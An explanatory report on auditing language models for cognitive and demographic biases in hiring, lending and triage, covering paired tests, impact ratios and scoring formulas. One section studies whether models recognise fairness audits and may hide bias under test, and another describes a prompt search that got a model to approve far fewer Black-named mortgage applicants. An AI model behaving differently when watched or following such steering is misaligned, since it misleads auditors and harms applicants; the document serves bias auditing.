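# Auditing language models for cognitive biases in hiring, lending and similar decisions

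## What a cognitive bias means in a model that advises on people

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Employers and lenders use such models, usually alongside other software, when they decide whom to interview, hire or lend to. In this setting, a cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by how a decision is presented or processed rather than by the relevant facts. An audit tests for such biases by checking whether the model's judgments about people change with things that should make no difference, such as the order of a list or the wording of a question.

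Most audits of these systems test whether outcomes differ by race, sex, age or another protected characteristic (an attribute on which the law forbids discrimination). A model could pass such an audit and still have a cognitive bias, such as favouring whichever applicant is listed first.

Models are used in much the same way in hiring and lending. The model receives a résumé with a job description, or a loan application with bank statements, along with a prompt containing written instructions for what to produce. It returns a score, a yes or no, a ranking or a few sentences of advice. Then either a person acts on the output or a rule is applied to it, such as rejecting every application that scores under 60. The person may catch a bad recommendation, although people also tend to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking (automation bias).

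AI is common in hiring but not universal. SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% said their HR function used AI, and 27% reported its use in recruiting, for tasks such as parsing résumés and matching candidates to jobs. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so the share using language models may well be smaller.

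Lending is further behind in adopting language models, at least in Europe. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, most of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none of them used generative AI, which includes language models, to score credit. They stayed with older machine-learning methods, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on behalf of the ECB's supervisors, described banks using generative AI for other work, analysing documents and supporting front-line staff. Some lenders elsewhere go further. Jiangsu Su Merchants Bank, a Chinese digital bank, told China Daily (2026) that it now uses a decision system built on large models throughout its loan process.

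*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that about two-thirds of the 352 financial firms that answered its industry survey do not monitor their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination.

### The idea and its main forms

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the concept its modern form in two articles in the journal *Science*. In "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974) they argued that people estimate uncertain quantities with mental shortcuts that mostly work but lead to errors in predictable directions. In one experiment they spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked what the percentage was. The median guess was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those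 who saw it stop at 65.

"The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981) described a disease that threatens 600 lives. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain one. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Only the wording had changed, so the difference between the groups had to come from the wording. This design is easy to apply to software because it needs no theory of the mind.

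Psychologists have since catalogued a great many biases. Five of them matter most for decisions about applicants.

| Bias | What moves the judgment | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | A number or judgment seen earlier | The model proposes a higher starting salary when the prompt happens to mention an unrelated $120,000 |
| Framing effect | Different words for the same facts or question | The model backs a loan when the question is "Approve?" and opposes it when the question is "Decline?" |
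| Status quo bias | The presentation of one option as the existing arrangement | The model prefers the current contractor to an equally good new one |
| Position effect | The candidate's place in the list | An applicant gets an interview from the top of the list and loses it from third place |
| Attraction effect | A third option that is clearly worse than one of the others | Adding candidate C, who resembles A but has less experience, moves the recommendation from B to A |

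Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, turned several of these biases into tests on college admissions. Their anchoring test uses the model's own earlier decisions as the anchor instead of a number. They showed a model a series of student profiles, kept its earlier decisions in the conversation, and shuffled the order of the profiles to see whether its decision on the same student changed. An auditor therefore has to test separately for anchoring on an irrelevant number in the prompt and anchoring on past decisions. For status quo bias, they told the model that it had worked with one of four students during a summer internship, without saying whether that had gone well.

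### Why the term covers behaviour only

Tversky and Kahneman attributed their results to processes in the human mind. Echterhoff and colleagues state that language models do not possess cognition, and claim only that some of the models' answers functionally resemble human bias. Applied to a model, the term means that its recommendation changed when the relevant facts did not. It does not imply that the model took a mental shortcut or became attached to the status quo. Biases in this behavioural sense are widespread. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) found bias-consistent answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases across 45 models.

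The restriction also has a practical reason. Models don't simply reproduce human psychology, so an auditor can't borrow the list of human biases and expect to find all of them at roughly human strength. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic experimental questions to four families of models. On questions about preferences, such as the choice between a sure gain and a gamble, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational human answer to four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer and larger models answered less like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. All of these models are several generations old, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the results are a reason not to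 assume that a more capable model will be less biased, or more biased, across the board.

### Where the shifts may come from

The obvious explanation is that models pick up human habits of judgment from the human writing they learn from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the most direct test of this. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which is called pretraining, and then learns from examples of requests and good answers, which is called instruction tuning. The researchers tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases to see which ones resembled each other.

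Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. The same pattern also appeared in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

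A score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a good deal. The effect attributed to pretraining also may not come from the text alone, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in the text they learned from. Itzhak and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and the possibilities include the choice of texts, their filtering and the way software splits them into pieces. The experiment shows that, in a few small models, the pattern of biases is mostly in place before instruction tuning. The most likely explanation is that the pattern comes from human habits in the text, but this hasn't been demonstrated.

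Later training also affects bias, though the direction is harder to predict. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the attraction effect and two other biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models. The 2025 experiment found mixed results for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values match the human bias, tuning raised T5's score from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered OLMo's from zero to −0.13.

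In a further stage, many developers reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters may well reward human-looking preferences, and Bini and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains their results. The swap of instruction datasets could not test that conjecture.

The effect of position is the best understood of the candidate causes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in many layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every token draws in information from other tokens, a step called attention. In most of these models, a rule called the causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. Early tokens can therefore influence more of the text than late ones, and this advantage builds up from layer to layer. Two other features counteract it. Each layer also passes on a copy of what a token already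 held (a residual connection), which preserves recent material at the end of the text, and the signals that encode word order often give more weight to nearby tokens.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put these forces into one formula. They describe a layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share that goes to attention. Multiplying the layers together gives the influence of each token on the model's next word. A toy case can be worked by hand: three tokens, two layers, attention spread evenly over whatever each token can see. With attention alone (λ = 1) the three tokens have 61%, 28% and 11% of the influence on the last position. With λ at one half the shares are 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle has become the weakest place to be.

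Real models show the same U shape. In 30 combinations of model and dataset, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer and compared the predicted and measured influence of tokens. The average distance between the two was 0.09, against 0.62 for a theory with attention alone. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also derives a bias towards early tokens from the causal mask, with word-order signals working against it. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) provides evidence that the imbalance affects answers. It tested the model on finding one entry in a list of 50 and traced its uneven performance largely to uneven attention.

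It is well established that the architecture makes position matter. But the U-shaped curve describes only the average influence of tokens, and the theory leaves out what the model learned to do with them. An employer therefore has to test a particular model with résumés to find out whether it favours the first or the last, and by how much.

### Bias, noise and relevance

Suppose a lender has a model give the same loan file a score out of 100 twenty times, and the scores range from 66 to 74 with an average of 70. This variation between repeated answers to the same case is noise, because it has no consistent direction. The lender then adds a sentence saying that the previous applicant was refused and runs the file twenty more times. The average falls to 64. This is a bias called anchoring, because the scores shift in a consistent direction in response to information that has no bearing on this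 applicant. If the lender had instead corrected the applicant's monthly debt payments from $400 to $1,400, the same fall would not be bias, because the model should take the higher payments into account.

A single pair of answers, one with the sentence and one without, could differ by six points through noise alone, so it proves very little. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but not the bias, and a lender who averages ten scores per file may just get steadier decisions with the same skew. Noise also does harm, since two applicants with identical files can get different answers. A biased answer can still be correct, as when an anchored estimate lands on the true figure by luck. Knipper and colleagues classify answers as biased or unbiased regardless of whether they are correct.

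Relevance is harder to establish, because no measurement can settle it. Suppose an auditor adds the line "fluent in Spanish" to several hundred résumés, changes nothing else, and finds that the model's scores rise by five points on average. The shift is real and systematic. For a nurse in a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients, five points may be too few. For a warehouse picker who works alone at night, there seems to be little reason to add any. In a loan application, the same line has no direct connection with the ability to repay, and it may hint at the applicant's national origin, which brings in discrimination law. The auditor could measure the same shift in all of these cases. Someone who knows the job, or who is responsible for the lending policy, has to decide whether the feature should count, preferably before seeing the result.

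The biases in the table need this kind of judgment to different degrees. "Approve?" and "Decline?" give the model the same facts, and few people would defend contradictory answers. An effect of list order is nearly as hard to defend, unless someone sorted the list by merit and told the model so. The internship in the status quo test is less clear, since the head of a laboratory might reasonably prefer a student whose work she has already seen. An earlier salary figure may be an arbitrary anchor or fair evidence of the going rate, depending on where it came from.

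## What demographic audits measure and what they miss

United States law forbids employers and lenders to mark applicants down for a few features, such as race and sex, so an auditor who shows that race affected a decision doesn't have to argue that it shouldn't have. Demographic audits test whether these features affect decisions. The two standard methods are the impact ratio, which compares how often a system selects members of different groups, and the correspondence test, which submits applications that are identical except for the name.

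### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor counts how many people in each group applied and what share of them the system selected. This share is the group's selection rate. The auditor then divides it by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a screener passes 120 of 200 White applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the employer intended.

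A ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance, so auditors check for statistical significance. They divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. In the example the screener passes 55% of all applicants, and the standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 0.061

The gap of 0.15 is 2.46 times its standard error, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 40 White and 20 Black applicants and the same two rates, it would be only 1.10 times its standard error, and the auditor could not rule out chance. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School and colleagues had a similar problem when they audited language models for hiring. Their impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language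 Models*.

An auditor also can't tell from the ratio why a gap exists. The groups may differ in relevant experience, and an employer whose procedure falls below 0.8 can still defend it as related to the job. The rule may also lose some official standing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has been planning to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines that contain the rule, and projected final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

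### The correspondence test

Economists have long studied human employers with correspondence tests, which remove any difference in qualifications between applicants. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal and compared the responses.

To run a demographic audit on a language model, the auditor takes a set of résumés and replaces the names with ones that survey respondents reliably associate with a particular race and sex. The model scores each résumé under every name, in a fresh session each time so that no answer can affect the next. Because every group has the same résumés, any consistent difference between the groups' average scores must come from the names. Tambe and colleagues ran such tests on 11 models. Women and members of racial minorities received slightly higher ratings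 than White men, often by a few percentage points, and the pattern persisted when the team changed the prompt.

Either method can find a fault that the other misses. A screener that rejects people with gaps in employment may select far fewer women than men. The impact ratio would show this, but a correspondence test would not, because the male and female copies of a résumé have the same gaps. A correspondence test would reveal that a screener marks down Black names, but the impact ratio could still be near 1 if the Black applicants for that job happened to be stronger than the rest.

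### A screener that passes both

Both methods compare groups, so neither can detect a fault that affects every group equally. Suppose a company has 240 vacancies, each with one Asian, one Black, one Hispanic and one White applicant. It shuffles the four applicants before showing them to the screener, and each of the 24 possible orders comes up exactly ten times. The screener ignores the applications and always picks whoever is first.

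Each group is first in 60 of the 240 lists, so the screener selects every group at a rate of 25%, and every impact ratio is 1.0. A correspondence test shows no difference either, because changing the first applicant's name doesn't change the result. Yet no decision depends on merit, and the best and worst of the four applicants are each selected about a quarter of the time.

If the company later sorts its lists by surname or time of application instead of shuffling them, and one group tends to come earlier, the same fault will produce a demographic disparity that an audit on shuffled lists would not have detected.

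No real model is likely to be this crude. How much position matters in practice depends on how large its effect is compared with the effects that demographic audits look for, and those effects are disputed.

### Why published tests point in opposite directions

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared eight earlier audits of language models. Two of them, including the 11-model study by Tambe and colleagues, found that the models favoured women or ethnic minorities. Four found that the models penalised these groups, and two had mixed results. Some of the conflicting studies audited the same model, GPT-3.5. In one of the mixed studies, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a set, but gave them lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time.

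The eight studies differ in models, materials and measures, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Lukk kept the models and materials constant and varied the format of the question. Fourteen models judged 600 requests for financial help with rent, medical bills or education, made under names that signalled race and sex.

When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, and the gains for Hispanic and Asian names were slightly smaller. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions below those with White names, and Black names had no effect. When the models divided $10,000 among requests that were identical apart from the names, nearly all of them gave everyone the same amount. An auditor of these models could therefore have reported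 a bias for minorities, a bias against some of them or no bias, depending on the format.

All of these effects are small. The stated cause of a person's need had a much larger effect. Requests received $469 more on average when the stated cause was outside circumstances rather than the person's own choices.

### Five current models in hiring, lending and triage

Lukk's reversal occurred in charity, which regulators do not supervise the way they supervise hiring and credit. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether it also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which have openly available weights, and Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. In each field, they paired each of 12 profiles with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two sexes.

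The models answered in three formats. They rated one application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no (to an interview, a loan or urgent care), or ranked four applications, with ties allowed. In the most important ranking lists, the four applications differed in quality as well as in the race that the names signalled. The researchers balanced these lists so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. They can therefore calculate the effect of race from all the lists together, even though a single list does not look like a test of racial bias.

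Three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) make 36 comparisons. One or two would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. None was significant after the correction. In hiring, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher, about half of Lukk's figure, and the gap in interview decisions was 0.2 percentage points on a base rate of 56%. The researchers had named the reversal between rating and ranking as their primary test before collecting data, but they did not find it.

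Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to one in nine moving up a place. In standard deviations, the gain was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The data do not establish that the position effect was larger, because the interval for the difference includes zero.

An audit that finds no bias rules out only disparities large enough for it to detect. To test how large that is, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran the same analysis on the altered data. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The analysis therefore works for moderate disparities but is unreliable for the small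 ones that are in dispute.

Because of this, the researchers collected more hiring rankings after seeing their first results. The enlarged sample rules out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in hiring, a limit below Lukk's 0.067. The smallest ranking effects the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either.

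Names were also the only signal of race, and the models may respond only weakly to them. Four of the five models mostly ran with reasoning (the steps many models write out before answering) turned off, although companies may leave it on. When the researchers turned it on for two models, the rating advantage of Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

The question format can't fully explain the disagreement, since changing it in hiring, lending and triage did not reverse the result. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's charity requests on their five models. The estimates were in the same direction as Lukk's, though neither was distinguishable from zero, and they suspect that something about those requests produces the reversal. Their rankings allowed ties, while earlier audits forced the models to choose an order, and forcing an order may cause part of the reversal. They also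 cite evidence that the direction of racial bias differs between older and newer models.

Mistakes in an audit's design can make a model appear biased for or against a group. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and found an average rating of 3.01 for applications with Black names and 3.43 for those with White names. This looked like a strong effect of wording, but the schedule had happened to put the Black names on weaker applications, which already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. Once every application carried each group's names equally often, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. When the true effects are a few hundredths of a point, a much smaller imbalance would be enough to change the sign of a result.

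### Whether models recognise the audit

An audit is also less informative if the model behaves differently under test. Four copies of one résumé under names that signal four different races look like a test of racial bias. Lukk found that when requests differed only in the names, models split the money equally in almost every case. When the requests also differed in other ways, the gaps between races grew from $36 to $121. The models may have detected the test and hidden a bias, or they may have learned to treat this kind of prompt with care because their training material included similar tests. The equal split could also be correct, since the requests were identical in every way that mattered.

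Lukk notes that models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of the need, which suggests a special response to race and sex. But the cause of someone's need may be a reason to give more or less, so this comparison is confounded. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, with lists of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They also showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request had been for, first as a multiple-choice question and later as an open-ended one.

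| Four candidates in one list | All four tied | "Fairness test", multiple choice | "Fairness test", own words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical applications, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, names of one race and sex | 0% | 74% | 5% |

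The models tied otherwise identical candidates whether the names or the hobbies differed, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. They are also not evidence of fairness, because a list in which every candidate is tied doesn't show which group the model would favour if it had to choose.

The table also shows that the models nearly always identified the transparent lists as tests. How often they did so for the disguised lists depended on how the researchers asked. When "a test of fairness" was an option, the models chose it for 70% of the lists with a racial contrast and 74% of those without one, so the option itself seems to have prompted the answer. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness for only 2% of the disguised lists. The disguise therefore appears to work, and an audit that relies on obvious copies measures how a model behaves when the purpose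 of the test is plain.

### Mortgage decisions

Earlier models showed much larger disparities in lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Price and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and gave each one three different credit scores and two races. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

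When applications stated the applicant's race, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants with otherwise identical files. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. The approval gap was wider for applicants with weaker credit, reaching 13.3 points at a score one standard deviation below average. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also recommended higher rates for Black applicants, although their approval gaps varied. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, gave a usable answer for nearly all White applicants but for only 74% of Black applicants. An auditor who discarded the applications without usable answers would have missed that difference.

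The revised paper also reports results for weaker signals of race. When a name replaced the explicit label, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 0.10. When the only signal was a city with a large or small Black population, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 and the approval gap was not significant. Two auditors could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model if one stated the applicant's race and the other used a name. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

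These models are now well out of date, and more recent tests with names have found little or no difference between groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, a difference of two applications, so it would pass a correspondence test.

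Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a language model holds for each token and updates at every layer. For each pair, they subtracted the numbers for the White-named application from those for the Black-named one, and averaged the results. The size of this average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last layer, just before the answer. The internal representations contained information related to race even though the model's decisions did not reflect it.

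To test whether this information could affect a decision, they took 32 White-named applications that the model had approved and added the average difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the middle layers while the model processed them. At a multiplier of 40, nearly all the approvals became denials. Subtracting the difference for denied Black-named applications produced few approvals. The intervention worked best on Black-named applications in another model, Qwen2.5, and produced no reliable change in Llama-3.1.

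Lenders don't alter a model's internal numbers in this way, and a large enough change might disrupt a decision for reasons unrelated to race. To check for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names associated with the same race, which had much less effect. But those names also differed less to begin with, so the change was smaller and the two tests aren't quite comparable.

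Their experiment with prompts is closer to ordinary use. They had a second model search for instructions that would widen the racial gap without asking for discrimination. The most effective one told the model to favour applicants whose name and region suggested "social credibility". On new applications, the model then approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. The weakest of the four prompts from the search produced a gap of less than two percentage points. But a real lender might write a vague instruction about an applicant's "fit", so an audit that finds no racial gap under one prompt is weak evidence about the same model under another.

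### Disparities that disappear when jobs are pooled

The best evidence from real applicants indicates that demographic bias is still a serious problem in automated selection, despite the small effects in recent name tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games, and software trained on game data from each employer's existing staff determined whether to recommend them. The software was not a language model and did not use résumés, so the figures do not carry over directly to current systems, but they do show what can happen to real applicants under a system that its maker had tried to make fair.

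Across all applications combined, the recommendation rates look acceptable. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold.

But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidelines apply the rule job by job. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratios separately for each position and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%, after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

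Pooling results across jobs hides such disparities because opposite gaps cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 80 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 20 for finance jobs, and it recommends 50 White applicants for each. Both groups have 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.0. In finance alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.4.

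About 60% of the applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did, so they expect that the true extent of adverse impact is larger than they measured. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't tell whether an employer could have justified a particular disparity.

A correspondence test would have found none of this, because the software was never given a name. Tests for position or framing effects would not have found it either. An employer needs both demographic audits and tests for these effects. The tests can expose faults that the audits miss, such as a screener always picking the first candidate, but an employer that ran only those tests could overlook serious harm to one group.

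Some of the harm in the pymetrics records did not depend on group membership. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that did not all use one vendor. There, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what would be expected by chance. A shared screening system can reject the same people for many jobs, and the impact ratio does not detect this unless those people come disproportionately from one group.

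## How a test for a cognitive bias is built and scored

In a paired test, the auditor gives a model two versions of one case that differ in a single feature and compares the answers. A correspondence test varies the applicant's name, while a test for a cognitive bias varies some part of the presentation, such as a number mentioned in passing. The auditor doesn't need to know the right decision, because two versions with the same relevant facts should get the same decision.

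*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used 30,000 such pairs to test 20 models for 30 biases. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now well out of date. The design is still worth following step by step because the researchers documented it unusually well and others were still using its test cases in late 2026.

### Writing the two versions

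Malberg and colleagues started with a list of 188 human biases, counted the publications that discuss each in connection with management, and kept the 30 most discussed. They skipped a few, such as the placebo effect, because they saw no clear way to test a model for them. The list therefore reflects what researchers write about managers. It includes anchoring, framing and status quo bias but not the position effect or the attraction effect, so an employer that compares candidates side by side would have to add both.

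They then wrote a pair of templates for each bias, a control and a treatment. In the control version of one anchoring case, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. It chooses one of eleven levels, from 0% to 100%. The treatment version is identical except for an extra question before the main one, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87 was generated at random, so it carries no information about the right budget.

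Other biases need a different kind of pair. For the framing effect, both versions report the same statistic but word it differently, such as a 90% success rate in one and a 10% failure rate in the other. For status quo bias, both versions offer the same two options, but each labels a different one as the existing arrangement. Switching the label distinguishes a model with a status quo bias, which will choose whichever option has the label, from one that simply prefers option A and will choose it both times.

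The templates contain gaps for the details. The researchers had GPT-4o write 200 management scenarios, covering eight jobs in each of 25 industries, and fill the gaps to suit each scenario. Any gap that appears in both versions of a test gets the same text, so the pair differs only in the intended feature. Five variants of each scenario for each of 30 biases make 30,000 pairs.

Automatically generated text can spoil a test. For example, a stray figure in the budget scenario would act as a second anchor, so the anchoring template forbids numbers. A software check found that 98.4% of the generated texts met this requirement. The researchers also read 300 of the finished pairs and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

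Each model could reason freely before choosing an option, and a separate request extracted the choice from its answer. In a random half of the tests, the researchers reversed the order of the options, because models tend to favour options in certain positions. Testing all 20 models cost $793.55, so a lender or employer could afford a test on this scale.

### Turning two answers into a score

Malberg and colleagues score every pair with one formula:

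score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control version, a₂ is the answer to the treatment version, and y₁ and y₂ are reference values. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that shifts in the direction of the human bias are positive. For anchoring, the natural reference value is the anchor itself. Suppose the anchor is 90% and the model allocates 40% without it and 60% with it. The first answer is 50 points from the anchor and the second is 30, so the score is (50 − 30)/50 = 0.40. A score of 0 means the answer did not move, and a score of 1 means it moved all the way to the anchor. The 20 models averaged 0.39 on anchoring, and GPT-4o scored 0.60.

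Because the formula divides by the larger distance, the score depends heavily on where the model started. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused some of the same cases but divided the shift by the length of the answer scale. The two methods can rank the same answers in opposite orders:

| Answer without the anchor | Answer with an anchor of 90% | Score relative to the anchor | Shift as a share of the scale |
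| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A lender would probably care most about the last row, where the anchor moved the decision by 40 points. But when shifts are scored relative to the anchor, this one scores half as much as a ten-point shift. Reporting shifts in their original units, such as percentage points or dollars of salary, avoids this problem.

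Averaging the scores can also make random answers look biased. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picks options at random. Its signed scores average zero, because random answers have no consistent direction. But the researchers also report absolute scores, which drop the minus signs before averaging. On this measure the random program gets 0.54, which is higher than any of the real models, whose scores range from 0.32 to 0.41.

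An absolute score mixes bias with erratic answers, because two random answers usually differ. If the model answers 20% and then 80% in one pair, and 80% and then 20% in the next, the shifts cancel in a signed average but not in an absolute one. A model with an absolute score of 0.35 could have a good deal of either bias or randomness. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, tied for the lowest absolute score even though it failed to choose an option in a third of the cases.

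The signed average misses the effect of a number that raises some applicants' scores and lowers others' by the same amount, because the changes cancel out. An auditor who wants to find such effects has to measure the noise directly by repeating cases.

### Counting changed decisions

Lenders and employers often want a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a lender gives a model 1,000 loan files twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence saying that the previous applicant was approved.

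| | Approved with the sentence | Refused with the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved without the sentence | 520 | 30 |
| Refused without the sentence | 60 | 390 |

The model approves 550 files without the sentence and 580 with it, a net shift of three percentage points. The 910 files with the same decision in both versions give no information about the direction of a bias. If the sentence had no effect on balance, the other 90 would split about evenly, with 45 moving each way. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the real split departs from an even one:

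(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and a value of 10 or more about once in 600 tests, so the lender can be fairly confident that the sentence makes approval more likely.

The pairing matters a great deal here. An auditor who treated the two sets of decisions as separate groups would compare 55% with 58%, using the standard error from the impact ratio example:

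√(0.565 × 0.435 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.022

The gap of 0.03 is 1.35 times this standard error, below the threshold of 1.96, so the auditor would miss the bias. Most of the variation between loan decisions comes from differences between applicants, and comparing each file with itself removes that variation.

The effect would also go undetected if the model were less consistent. If 260 decisions moved towards approval and 230 moved away, the net shift would still be three points, but the statistic would be 900/490, or 1.8.

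McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Running a hundred files ten times each produces 1,000 pairs, but they contain only a hundred applicants, and a quirk of one file shows up ten times. The auditor should average the runs for each file before comparing the averages across files.

### Separating bias from noise

The lender can run the unchanged files a second time to find out how many of the 90 changes the sentence caused. Suppose that 44 decisions move to approval and 42 move to refusal. Then 8.6% of decisions change with no change in the input, compared with 9% when the sentence is there. Reporting that the sentence altered 9% of loan decisions would be misleading, since nearly as many would have changed anyway. The evidence of bias is in the direction of the changes, which split 60 to 30 with the sentence and 44 to 42 without it.

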